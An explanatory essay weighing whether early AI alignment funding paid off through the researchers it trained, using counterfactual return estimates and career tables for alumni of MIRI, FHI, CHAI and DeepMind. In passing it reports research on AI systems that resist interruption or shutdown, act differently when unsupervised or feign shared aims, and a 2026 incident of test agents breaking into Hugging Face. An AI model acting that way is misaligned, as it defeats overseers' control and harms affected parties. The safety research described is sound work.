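# Trained researchers as the main return on early alignment funding

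## What the human-capital defence claims and how it could be tested

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, especially systems that may one day exceed human abilities. Before 2020 the field was small. Five organisations did much of the work, and philanthropists funded a good part of it. Then large language models, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing, became the leading kind of AI. Much of the earlier research was about quite different systems.

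Some of the people who did early alignment research have since led work on language-model safety, which means making systems built on large language models behave as intended and testing whether they do. The human-capital defence of the early spending is that it paid off mainly through the people it trained, whatever became of their projects. This claim is hard to check because it depends on what would have happened without the funding or the research post, which a list of distinguished alumni can't show.

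### The early groups and their funders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the five. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for years mostly wrote for the public and hosted conferences. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, according to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk. That research, called agent foundations, was mathematical work on how an ideal reasoning agent should decide, predict and reason about itself. A typical problem was how such an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it lacks the computing power to check. MIRI added a second agenda, closer to machine learning, in May 2016. Its budget was about $2 million a year. MIRI (2016) reported a $300,000 gift from Blake Borgeson shortly before Open Philanthropy's first grant of $500,000. In October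 2017 Open Philanthropy committed a further $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Its first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI became a major subject only around 2011, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). FHI took on its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Its researchers studied how to keep a powerful system isolated, how to make it accept correction or interruption, and how it might learn people's values by watching them. Until 2016, about 60% of FHI's money came from Oxford's Martin School and the rest from a reinsurance company and private donors. Open Philanthropy then became the main funder, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million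 in 2018, though much of the larger grant went unspent because the university restricted hiring. FHI closed in 2024.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, under Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. Russell already had smaller grants from the Future of Life Institute, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Leverhulme Trust. CHAI worked mainly on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from what they do. According to its Wikipedia article, it also worked on machines that could override their own off switch.

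Business Insider reported that DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega for its safety group, but did not know when the group had started. By November 2017 all three had co-written *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of safety tests for reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error against a numerical reward. In each test, a program moves about a small grid. The researchers check, for instance, whether it lets someone interrupt it, avoids side effects, or behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. Two years later Leike led one of three teams in DeepMind's technical group on artificial general intelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019).

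OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Most of its early work went into advancing AI itself, as Open Philanthropy (2017) noted when it gave the organisation $30 million over three years. Its researchers included Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who wrote *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Jan Leike and others at DeepMind. The paper, which is on the reading list for the interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, is an early example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system using a score learned from people's comparisons of its outputs.

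The defence depends partly on who paid for the researchers' work and training. A philanthropist can claim some credit for a doctoral student at CHAI or a fellow at MIRI. DeepMind paid its own safety researchers, so their later careers are little evidence of what philanthropy bought, unless donations had helped them reach the company. Credit is also hard to assign at OpenAI, because Open Philanthropy gave general support to an organisation with other large backers, and expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and a board seat rather than from the money.

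### The charge

Critics hold that most of this work concerned systems unlike language models, and so did little for the safety of the AI that companies went on to build. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had similar doubts before its 2016 grant, when it asked them and outside academics to review five of MIRI's recent results. The advisers agreed strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They also compared the output under review to one to three years' work by a bright graduate student without a supervisor. Today's systems came quickly and through deep learning, though whether they count as transformative is debatable.

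Assessments of MIRI's research were mixed. Reviewers thought one of the five results was technically impressive, and a well-regarded machine learning researcher later praised MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. That review helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase its support in 2017, though it remained sceptical of the research on balance.

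Other groups besides MIRI also had other systems in mind. In late 2017, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau observed in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* that most technical safety research so far had been theoretical. Their own tests were empirical, but they still studied an agent seeking reward on a grid. Leike later described the expectation behind such work in a December 2022 essay, partly preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*. He wrote that a few years earlier, general AI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would know little about human values. A language model starts from human writing, which gives the alignment problem a different starting point. Sandberg recounts that in 2019 Eric Drexler was already objecting within FHI that safety research relied too heavily on the picture of AI as a single agent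 with goals.

Even so, the charge applies to most, but not all, of the early work. RLHF was later used on language models, and the question of whether a system behaves differently when nobody is watching applies to a chatbot as well as to a program on a grid. Someone could defend the early projects on those grounds, but the human-capital defence doesn't depend on them, because its claim is that the salary was well spent even if the project contributed nothing.

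### The defence

In the July 2025 forum post *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?*, Alejandro Acelas sets out a version of the defence that divides the field's history into three stages. Before 2016, writers such as Bostrom established why AI safety mattered and what people might do about it. From about 2016 to 2021, those writers and their keenest supporters began direct work. Acelas grants that much of this work may have had little impact of its own, but says it built skills and career capital. From 2022, when AI drew wide attention, the field had its arguments ready and experienced people who could bring newcomers into useful work.

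This is the defence in outline, but it gives only limited support to early research posts. Acelas uses "career capital" to mean organisations, connections and experience of running programmes at least as much as research skill. His examples for the middle stage include university groups, an introductory course and a policy centre, but only one of the five early groups, CHAI. He also calls the story simplified and asks readers what it leaves out. Someone could accept all of it and still doubt that three years on a mathematical problem made anyone better at studying language models.

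Funders gave reasons of this kind well before language models came to dominate AI, so the defence was not invented afterwards to excuse disappointing research. Open Philanthropy argued in 2016 that supporting MIRI would increase the number of technical people thinking carefully about AI risk, mostly without drawing them away from places where they might do more good. It hoped that CHAI would bring additional researchers into safety and help those already there do better work. It had several aims for a May 2017 grant to Percy Liang's group at Stanford, and put a pipeline of younger researchers first. When it explained the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy went further and ranked building a field that could respond to many possible futures above any particular line of research. These documents show what Open Philanthropy wanted, but not whether the grants achieved it.

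Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, backs recruitment and training on a more general ground, often called the multiplier argument. Suppose a researcher can spend some time on her own work or on bringing an equally talented friend into the field for the rest of his career. Recruiting the friend adds almost a whole second career to her own. The argument depends on how good her own work would have been and on how reliably people can change one another's careers. On the second point, the funder cites its surveys of people in the field.

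Applied to the early groups, the multiplier argument explains why money spent on people might outperform money spent on results. But it also favours the cheapest way to bring people in, and a research institute is a slow and costly way to recruit. Open Philanthropy once gave MIRI $150,000 for stipends that would let programmers and other technical people leave their jobs and move into AI safety over three to six months. If recruitment is the whole return, early research posts have to be judged against schemes like that one. A defender can reasonably answer that newcomers need someone to learn from, and that existing research shows them there is something to work on, but this makes part of the case depend on the research again.

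### Selection and the three effects

The most obvious rival explanation for the alumni's success is selection. The early groups may have picked people who would have done well anyway. Business Insider reported that when DeepMind hired Krakovna, she already had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, so it would be odd to credit the company with her interest in AI risk. Sandberg writes that FHI's junior researchers have gone on to great things. No doubt many have, but FHI chose them for their promise, so either good selection or good training could explain their success.

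An early position could still have changed what happened next in three ways. The simplest is the entry effect, in which the position brought someone into safety work who would otherwise have stayed out or come later. The clearest case is a programmer who leaves an ordinary software job because MIRI offers a stipend.

The skill effect makes someone a better researcher in general. People can learn to choose manageable questions, run experiments, write papers and notice when an idea has failed, even on a project whose results nobody later uses. But the same training may be available elsewhere. A gifted student who turns down CHAI probably joins another good laboratory, so the relevant gain is how much more the student would learn at CHAI than at the other laboratory.

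The direction effect occurs when the content of an early project shapes which problems or methods the researcher chooses later. This is the most ambitious of the three claims, because it holds that the early research itself influences the later work. It is also the only one that can easily count against the funder. An early project may teach someone to see a problem that others miss, or it may leave them attached to a framework that no longer fits. A researcher who turns to experiments because theory got nowhere also shows a direction effect, though probably not one the funder intended.

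### Counting the return

The return that the defence claims can be written as a sum over everyone who received funding:

**R = Σᵢ [Vᵢ(with post) − Vᵢ(without post)]**

Here *i* stands for each funded person, Vᵢ(with post) for the value of that person's later work, and Vᵢ(without post) for the value of the later work they would have done without the early post. The sum leaves out the early research because the defence does not depend on its value. The second term accounts for selection. If someone would have done equally good work anyway, the two terms cancel, however good the work is.

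V can be simplified to years spent in language-model safety, times output per year, times the worth of the problems chosen. The entry effect changes the years, the skill effect changes the output, and the direction effect changes the worth of the problems. Real careers are messier, but this simplification shows why a single list of successful alumni can't be used to separate the three effects.

The return on early funding depends heavily on how many researchers would have entered the field without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a funder pays for fifty people, and twenty of them later spend five years each in language-model safety. The funder might report a return of 100 person-years. But suppose fifteen of the twenty would have entered the field anyway, and the early post made them 10% more productive. The gain attributable to the funding is then 10% of their 75 person-years, or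 7.5. The other five would never have entered the field, so all 25 of their person-years count, at ordinary productivity. The attributable return is 25 + 7.5 = 32.5 person-years, about a third of the reported figure.

Small changes in the assumptions move the answer a long way, while the 100 person-years that an observer would see stay the same:

| Invented assumption | Attributable return, in person-years |
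|---|---|
| Fifteen of the twenty would have come anyway, with a 10% skill gain | 32.5 |
| Ten would have come anyway | 55 |
| Nineteen would have come anyway | 14.5 |
| Fifteen would have come anyway, but with a 20% skill gain | 40 |
| Five of the fifteen would have come two years later | 42.5 |
| Early projects steered four of the fifteen to problems worth half as much | 21.5 |

Each person reclassified from "would have come anyway" to "would have stayed out" adds 4.5 person-years, while doubling the skill gain for all fifteen adds 7.5. On these numbers, being wrong about whether two people would have come anyway changes the total more than underestimating everyone's skill gain by half.

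The thirty people who did not go into language-model safety add nothing to this total, but the funder paid for them too, so any estimate of value for money has to include their cost. In a real calculation, some researchers' contributions might be negative, if critics are right that certain safety researchers mainly sped up AI. And if a safety team would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the field gained less than the individual's record suggests.

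Nobody can observe what alumni would have done without their funded posts. The essay *What just happened?* argues that the past could have gone many ways, and that people in the alignment field with incentives or a strong wish to have had an impact can dwell on the versions that suit them. This complaint applies equally to a funder who imagines that alumni would otherwise have gone into finance and to a critic who assumes that all of them would have entered the field anyway. Better evidence would come from what people were doing before the post, or from applicants who narrowly missed one.

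### How to recognise a direction effect

A direction effect is easier to trace than the other two, because papers record what people worked on, how and with whom. It would be supported if the later work shared a problem, a method or collaborators with the earlier project, or if a record from the time showed the person planning the link.

A shared problem is the weakest of these kinds of evidence when the problem is broad. Almost everyone in AI safety cares whether people can correct a system that misbehaves, so a researcher who studied interruption in a gridworld and later studies it in language models may simply be following the field. The match is stronger evidence if the problem was unusual, or if the later paper uses a distinction that the earlier project introduced.

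A shared method is usually stronger evidence, since researchers have to learn methods and often carry them from one subject to another. Training a system on people's comparisons is a specific technique, so its reappearance in a new setting needs explaining, though the technique may have become standard by then. A researcher who applied it to language models before it was common is more likely to have brought it from earlier work than one who adopted it along with everyone else.

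Collaborations are harder to interpret. People who worked together at an early group may carry its ideas into their next project, but they may also just like working together. If old colleagues reunite to work on an unrelated subject, the earlier post gave them a network, but the content of the old project did not influence their choice of subject.

Records from the time are the strongest evidence, because people tend to remember their careers as more planned than they were. A research agenda, grant application or interview from before the change can show that someone meant to continue a line of work. In a December 2019 interview with the Future of Life Institute, for example, Leike discussed his move from the theory of an idealised agent to experiments, and his work on reward modelling, in which a system learns from human judgements what to aim for. The interview shows what he was pursuing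 then, but it cannot show that he would have pursued something else without his post at DeepMind.

Testing whether early projects shaped the direction of later work requires a comparison with people who never held an early alignment post. If equally able outsiders reached the same problems at about the same time and with similar methods, the early projects probably made little difference to that direction, even where an alumnus's papers form an unbroken line from the early work to the later. Language models could have drawn everyone to the same questions by becoming the systems that most needed attention. A comparison among the alumni would also help. If researchers who had worked on agent foundations and researchers who had trained agents on grids later spread across language-model problems in the same proportions, it would be hard to maintain that the subject of the early project had shaped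 their later choices. Their early posts might still have recruited them or taught them a great deal.

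## Career records of early alignment researchers and of today's safety leaders

Career records can show what people who held early alignment posts did afterwards, or where the people who run language-model safety research today came from. Defenders of the early funding tend to use the second approach because it turns up more prominent people. But a funder in 2016 was paying for everyone on the staff, without knowing who would be running a team ten years later.

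Following early researchers forward and tracing recent safety leaders back give very different figures. Of the 37 early researchers in the forward count below, six lead language-model safety work and five more contribute to it. Six of eight recent heads of safety research came from the early groups.

### Following early researchers forward

A forward count should start from a list made before anyone knew how the careers would turn out. Author lists are good for this because they still include people who later lost interest. Staff pages are worse unless someone archived them at the time. MIRI's staff page, for example, shows that its chief operating officer joined in 2012 and its chief financial officer in 2015, but it omits everyone who has left.

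The count starts from four lists of researchers. The DeepMind and OpenAI lists together contain the thirteen people who wrote at least one of three papers: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), and DeepMind's 2018 paper on recursive reward modelling, a plan for using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. The FHI list contains three members of its 2016 technical safety team: Stuart Armstrong, Owain Evans and Jan Leike. The MIRI list contains the six people connected with its 2016 machine learning agenda or its 2018 work on embedded agency, which concerns agents that are part of the world they reason about. Their names come from AI Watch, Issa Rice's database of people in the field.

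The fourth list, CHAI's *Our People*, is less satisfactory. It gives the names of the centre's alumni, usually with the years they spent there and a later job. Sixteen of them began research posts before 2020. CHAI compiled the list afterwards, so it could have left people out, and a centre has little reason to track down former students who fell out of contact.

The count and the coding are this reference's own. Each person gets one code, for the latest post on record:

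- **Leads:** heads an organisation, team or independent research group that works mainly on language-model safety.
- **Contributes:** does such research without heading a group of that kind. Professors go here if language-model safety is one of several subjects in their lab.
- **Policy and community:** works on AI policy, ethics or social effects, or recruits and supports safety researchers.
- **Other company work:** works at or runs a company, without safety research as the main job. Chief executives go here even if their company has a large safety team.
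- **Other research:** stays with theory, or studies something else such as robotics.

| Starting list | People | Leads | Contributes | Policy and community | Other company work | Other research | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI research alumni who began before 2020 | 16 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Authors of the three DeepMind and OpenAI papers | 13 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
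| FHI technical safety team, 2016 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| People behind MIRI's 2016 and 2018 agendas | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All four lists, with Leike counted once | 37 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

16% lead language-model safety work, and 30% lead it or contribute to it. The second figure would rise to 51% if all eight people in the last column turned out to be doing safety research. That is unlikely, but the group is small enough that a few untraced careers can change the percentage a lot.

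Some of the career classifications are debatable. Dario Amodei counts here under "other company work" even though he runs Anthropic, which employs many safety researchers. Tom Brown, who co-founded Anthropic, and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, are in the same category. Legg was already a founder when he wrote the early papers, so his position today isn't evidence about training. Paul Christiano counts as a leader because of a government post he took in 2024.

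The MIRI row has only six people. Two former MIRI researchers, Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, have led well-known language-model safety teams, but neither belongs to the group behind the two agendas. Within that group, Eliezer Yudkowsky turned to public campaigning, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski stayed with agent foundations, and Andrew Critch became chief executive of Encultured AI. If MIRI's support contributed to language-model safety, it did so mainly through people who joined its staff rather than those who wrote the agendas.

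### What became of CHAI's alumni

CHAI is the best documented of the groups. The three leaders in its row are Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI; Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; and Rohin Shah, who works at Google DeepMind. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now a professor at MIT, counts as a contributor, as does a former student on OpenAI's model safety team.

Of the other eleven, three became professors in other areas. Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford and Jaime Fisac at Princeton work on robots that interact safely with people, and Karthika Mohan at Oregon State works on causal inference. Two went to Google or Google DeepMind for work outside safety, one went to a self-driving car company, and one joined OpenAI in a role that CHAI does not specify. Two more work on the social or ethical side of AI. Another looks after the community of researchers at FAR.AI, and the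 last completed a master's degree in 2023 and has no later job on record.

These careers would be respectable for any doctoral programme, but most of them don't support the human-capital defence, which depends on people having gone into language-model safety. Someone who cares about robots could reasonably value Sadigh's and Fisac's work for its own sake, but that would be a different defence of the funding.

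CHAI can also claim more credit for training some of these people than others. Five of the sixteen began their doctorates before CHAI opened in 2016. Sadigh was at Berkeley from 2012 to 2017, so the grant that launched CHAI covered at most the end of her training. Shah started in 2014, working on software that writes programs, and joined CHAI in his fourth year because he had become convinced that building safe AI was important. CHAI was not the source of that conviction, but it usefully gave him a place to act on it.

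The list also seems to be incomplete. In a September 2020 progress report, CHAI (2020) said it had around thirty graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, plus nine faculty investigators. (CHAI (2022) repeated these figures word for word nineteen months later, probably by copying them.) Only about twenty of the alumni, current students and affiliates on the website would have been students or postdocs there in September 2020, so about ten are missing. Some of them may have started in 2020 or had only a loose connection to the centre. But if ten belonged on the forward list and none now leads a safety team, CHAI's share of leaders falls from three in sixteen to three in twenty-six.

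The count leaves out Lawrence Chan, who evaluates language models at METR, and Daniel Filan, a research manager at the training programme MATS, because CHAI gives no starting year for either. Including both would raise the share who lead or contribute from five in sixteen to six in eighteen.

### People whom the forward lists miss

Forward lists are also biased, because they include only people with a formal place on them. Three of today's best-known safety leaders, Geoffrey Irving, Beth Barnes and Buck Shlegeris, appear on none of the four lists. Irving worked on safety at OpenAI but wrote none of the three papers. Shlegeris was at MIRI. Barnes was in CHAI's first group of interns in 2017, but the count of CHAI alumni excludes interns.

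A count that follows CHAI's interns forward from their internships should include Barnes only if it includes all the others. Adding her alone because she became famous would mean selecting people by their later success. CHAI names at least twenty former interns from several years, but has not updated most of their biographies since their internships. It still lists Barnes as a researcher at OpenAI, though she went on to found METR. Alex Turner appears twice, once as a fourth-year doctoral student in Oregon and once as a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

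Conference lists include some people who are missing from staff lists and papers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019), Daniela Amodei managed OpenAI's natural language processing team and ran its people operations in January 2019, after five years at the payments company Stripe. She later co-founded Anthropic. She wouldn't be on any list of early safety researchers, but she has probably influenced how safety researchers work more than most of the people on such a list would have.

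The FHI row misses a different group, the institute's policy staff, because it covers only technical staff. Rice's database links Helen Toner and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh to FHI. Both now sit on the board of GovAI, a research centre that began inside FHI. Toner is also interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, and Ó hÉigeartaigh directs a programme on AI at Cambridge. Under the defence's definition, which counts only language-model safety researchers, FHI gets no credit for either of them. This is a reason to be careful about treating the definition as a measure of everything FHI's funders bought.

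Rice's database is bigger, with 9,061 positions at 155 organisations, but it does not solve these problems. No end date is given for 6,172 of the positions, so the person may still be there or the departure may not have been recorded. Barnes appears under both Beth and Elizabeth, with different employers. Leike's entry lists the Australian National University, FHI, MIRI and DeepMind but lacks OpenAI and Anthropic, where he did his work on language models. The database also includes donors and advisers, and even Stephen Hawking. Rice fairly describes it as mostly a sociological record of who is associated with the field. It is useful for finding names to follow up, but a percentage computed directly from it would mean very little.

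### Twelve careers

The next table lists twelve of the best-documented careers. They were chosen because the people are well known, so the table can't be used to estimate a success rate. People in the field change jobs quickly, so the table gives the year of the latest record for each person's last listed post. A post last recorded in 2024 or 2025 may have ended by October 2026.

| Person | Early post | In between | Latest post on record |
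|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | FHI, then DeepMind | OpenAI, from 2021 | Alignment research at Anthropic (2026) |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Founded the Alignment Research Center | Head of AI Safety, US AI Safety Institute (2024) |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI | DeepMind | Chief scientist, UK AI Security Institute (2025) |
| Rohin Shah | CHAI | None | Leads safety and alignment research on advanced AI at Google DeepMind (2025) |
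| Evan Hubinger | MIRI | None | Leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment methods (2025) |
| Buck Shlegeris | MIRI | None | Chief executive, Redwood Research (2025) |
| Owain Evans | FHI | None | Leads a research group in Berkeley (2026) |
| Beth Barnes | CHAI intern | DeepMind, OpenAI, Alignment Research Center | Head of METR (2025) |
| Adam Gleave | CHAI | None | Founder and head of FAR.AI (2026) |
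| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | CHAI | None | Professor at MIT (2026) |
| Victoria Krakovna | DeepMind | None | Research scientist, Google DeepMind (2025) |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain, then OpenAI | None | Interpretability research at Anthropic (2025) |

The source for Christiano's entry is a U.S. Department of Commerce announcement in which Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, named him to the government institute's leadership. Evans's group studies deception and truthfulness in language models, and whether a model can tell what situation it is in. Olah was already known for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, when he worked at Google Brain, which was not one of the early groups. The skills he brought to his safety post at OpenAI can't be credited to that post.

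Seven of the twelve are on the forward lists. The five missing are Irving, Hubinger, Shlegeris, Barnes and Olah. Their absence shows how narrow the lists are, though broader lists would also include many more unknown people.

Some of these jobs now carry public responsibility. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune reported in August that METR and Redwood, the organisations that Barnes and Shlegeris built, had published reports on the incident alongside OpenAI's own.

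### Counting back from today's leaders

The backward count covers one head of safety research from each of eight organisations. Six of these heads are in the table above: Leike for Anthropic, Shah for Google DeepMind, Irving for the UK AI Security Institute, Barnes for METR, Shlegeris for Redwood and Gleave for FAR.AI. The other two are Johannes Heidecke, who was head of safety systems at OpenAI in 2025, and Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research and still runs it. Six of the eight held a post at one of the early groups before 2020.

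That share depends on who counts as the head of each organisation and which organisations are included. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley robotics professor, has overseen a broader part of Google DeepMind's safety work than Shah has. She belonged to CHAI, but CHAI did not train her, because she was already a professor with her own laboratory. Counting her instead of Shah gives five of eight. Keeping Shah and adding the Center for AI Safety and Evans's group gives eight of ten if Hendrycks counts as a CHAI alumnus, and seven of ten if he does not. CHAI says he was there from 2018 to 2022, but Rice's database links him to Berkeley and not to CHAI.

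Most plausible versions therefore put the share between 60% and 80%. That is higher than we would expect if early alignment researchers were no more likely to lead safety teams than other machine learning researchers of their age. The finding favours the early groups, but it is hard to say what it is evidence of.

#### The missing denominator

A list that starts with today's safety leaders and traces their careers back contains only people who succeeded. It leaves out someone who spent three years at MIRI and went back to software, and someone who tried to start a safety organisation and ran out of money. This survivorship bias affects outsiders as well as alumni. To learn whether an early post improved a person's chances of becoming a leader, a researcher would need to know how many alumni and how many outsiders did not become leaders.

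Suppose that N early researchers produced six of the heads and that M comparable outsiders produced the other two. The early researchers' advantage is the ratio of the two success rates:

**(6/N) ÷ (2/M) = 3M/N**

If N, the number of early researchers, were 200 (an invented figure) and the comparable outsiders were 2,000 people with doctorates in machine learning, the early researchers would have been thirty times as likely to become safety leaders. But most of those 2,000 had no interest in AI risk. A better comparison would be people of similar ability who were already worried about AI risk before 2020 and didn't get one of the early research posts. If there were 400 of them, the early researchers would have been six times as likely to become leaders. If there were only 67, the two groups would have been about equally likely.

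Nobody has counted that group, though the files of rejected applicants at MIRI, CHAI and FHI would be a good place to start.

#### Seniority and money

Even a large advantage need not come from training. Language-model safety grew quickly after 2020, and the first people to enter a fast-growing field tend to end up leading it. They have had longer to build a reputation and know more people in the field, which makes them obvious choices to run new organisations. Barnes and Gleave could have been strong candidates for such roles by 2022 even if they had learned nothing from their early posts.

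If an early post put someone ahead of other candidates to lead a safety organisation, that is an entry effect and counts as a return on the funding. But the value of being early is partly relative. If MIRI and CHAI had hired nobody, someone else would have been the most experienced person available when the money arrived, and today's safety organisations might have had different leaders who were almost as good.

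The later money was also tied to the earlier money. Coefficient Giving, which supported MIRI, CHAI and FHI under its old name, counts MATS and FAR.AI's events among the largest recipients of its grants for recruiting and training people. A funder that knows and trusts someone from an earlier grant is more likely to back their next project. This may be a sensible way to give away money, but it means the share of alumni among today's leaders partly reflects the funder's own choices.

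Philanthropists also did not train everyone in the 75%. Irving did his early safety work at OpenAI, and Leike spent some time at FHI but much longer at DeepMind. Barnes interned at CHAI, then worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Shlegeris at MIRI, and Gleave and Shah at CHAI, are the clearest cases of future safety leaders whom donors supported for a substantial period.

### Leaders who came from outside

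The careers of people who reached similar positions without early posts give some idea of what the alumni might have done without those posts. Hobbhahn is the most useful case. Asya, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, collected his account and those of several other people whose work she rates highly. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work.

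He started part-time safety research in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He then paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023, and decided that the biggest problem was AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Nobody seemed to be testing models for this, so he founded Apollo to do it, roughly a year after he began safety research.

Hobbhahn's career shows that someone could lead a language-model safety group by 2023 without having spent several years on an early alignment project. Ordinary training in machine learning, a strong prior interest and a short specialised programme were enough for him. This is a difficulty for the defence of early alignment funding, particularly its claim about skills.

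Another of Asya's cases comes close to the near-miss comparison. Ryan Kidd, who has co-led MATS since late 2022, took a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland. His interest moved from climate change to nuclear winter and then to AI. He applied to FHI without success, joined the pilot of the programme that became MATS, and sent one of its organisers a document on how to improve it. The organisers then invited him to join them. The rejection did not stop him from rising in the field. Still, he runs a training programme rather than a research team, and one applicant who did well after a rejection can't represent all the others, some of whom presumably gave up.

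These cases also have a survivorship problem. Asya chose people who she thinks are doing important work, and her job is to fund the kinds of programme that many of them passed through. She did not look for people who took the same courses and then went into unrelated careers.

#### How far outside they were

Hobbhahn held no early post, but his interest began with a book that Bostrom wrote while running FHI. Kidd was moved by *The Precipice*, a book by Toby Ord, another FHI philosopher. Heidecke's early affiliations in Rice's database are AI Safety Camp and Road to AI Safety Excellence, two efforts to train newcomers to the field. None of the eight heads on the backward list clearly reached the job without some contact with people who were worried about AI before 2020.

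Outsiders are an imperfect comparison group because the early groups may also have helped people they never employed. If so, comparing alumni with outsiders will make the groups look less useful than they were. In these accounts, however, the help came mostly from books and introductory programmes rather than research positions.

The one link back to the research posts is that early researchers now teach others. Evans mentors newcomers through MATS and a similar fellowship called Astra, and some of Asya's younger subjects got their start at Redwood, which Shlegeris runs. The equation for the return on early funding could count part of a student's later work toward the mentor's, though by 2023 students had many other people to learn from.

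#### Leaders from academic machine learning

Established academics form another comparison group. Dragan earned her doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon and built a laboratory at Berkeley before taking a senior safety position at Google DeepMind. Jacob Steinhardt studied machine learning at Stanford and is now a professor at Berkeley. One of his main subjects is how people can oversee models too large for anyone to understand. Both had ties to CHAI, Dragan as one of its professors and Steinhardt as an affiliate, but neither's academic career depended on it.

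Yoshua Bengio became a leader in AI safety without any apprenticeship in early alignment research. He spent decades on deep learning at Montreal, turned publicly to the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and launched a safety nonprofit called LawZero in 2025. Few people could follow him, however, because he already had one of the strongest reputations in computer science. A safety field made up of people like him would also have started late.

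Academics sometimes came to alignment methods, as well as alignment jobs, from other fields. Khanh Nguyen worked in natural language processing and took his doctorate at the University of Maryland. Before he became a postdoctoral fellow at CHAI, he had already used reinforcement learning from human ratings to improve the text that a system produced, so at least that method could be learned without an early alignment post.

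### Whom the early groups selected

Richard Ngo's recollections make it seem less likely that alumni of DeepMind's early safety team succeeded simply because the team had hired the best machine learning researchers around. In *What just happened?*, Ngo, who joined the company in 2018, recalls that Legg had recently founded two teams that took human-level AI unusually seriously for DeepMind. One was the technical safety team, on which Ngo worked, and the other tried to build such an AI by training agents in simulated worlds. He writes that both teams had trouble recruiting, and that the safety team mainly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds.

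This is one person's memory of one team, but it fits some of the records. Krakovna's doctorate was in statistics. Leike and Tom Everitt both came from the Australian National University and had worked on the theory of idealised agents, which is very different from the deep learning that DeepMind was famous for.

If Ngo is right, this strengthens the human-capital defence in one way. People without the usual credentials would have found it harder to get a research job at another leading laboratory, so their alternatives to the safety team may have been considerably worse, and more of their later work can be credited to the post. The recruiting trouble also supports the defence, because a team that struggles to fill its places can't easily replace someone who doesn't join.

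But it also suggests a different kind of selection, because a team that most machine learning researchers didn't want to join will attract people who already care a great deal about its subject. Those people are also the most likely to have found another way into safety work. So Ngo's account weakens the idea that DeepMind simply picked strong researchers who would have done well anywhere, which makes a skill effect more plausible. It also strengthens the idea that DeepMind picked committed researchers who would have entered the field anyway, which makes an entry effect less plausible.

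The other groups chose people differently. CHAI recruited largely through Berkeley's doctoral programme, where admission depends on conventional academic promise. Gleave arrived from a well-known machine learning group at Cambridge. Prior commitment mattered at CHAI too. Barnes had co-founded a society concerned with the long-run future while a student at Cambridge. Both kinds of selection could explain the later careers of CHAI alumni, so a comparison group would need to match them on ability as well as interest.

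MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) set out a plan to add ten research staff by the end of 2019, partly because its new research needed skills that were much easier to hire for. It had added three between its late-2017 fundraiser and the review. One was Edward Kmett, a prominent developer in the programming language Haskell. Another recruit, according to MIRI's *December 2018 newsletter* (2018), had spent three years at a software start-up and won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Recruits like these had obvious careers outside safety, so it is easier to believe that MIRI drew them into the field than it is for a doctoral student who was already looking for an AI risk group. They would also have done well almost anywhere, so their later success alone would not show that MIRI had made them better at research.

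A count that works backward from today's safety leaders would miss Ngo himself. He moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021, has since left, and now criticises much of what the field did. He recalls being very unproductive for part of his time on DeepMind's safety team, and attributes this to feeling alienated from the work. People who run organisations seldom publish such accounts of their early jobs, and those who left after a bad experience usually have no staff page where anyone could look for one.

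## Case histories of human feedback and debate

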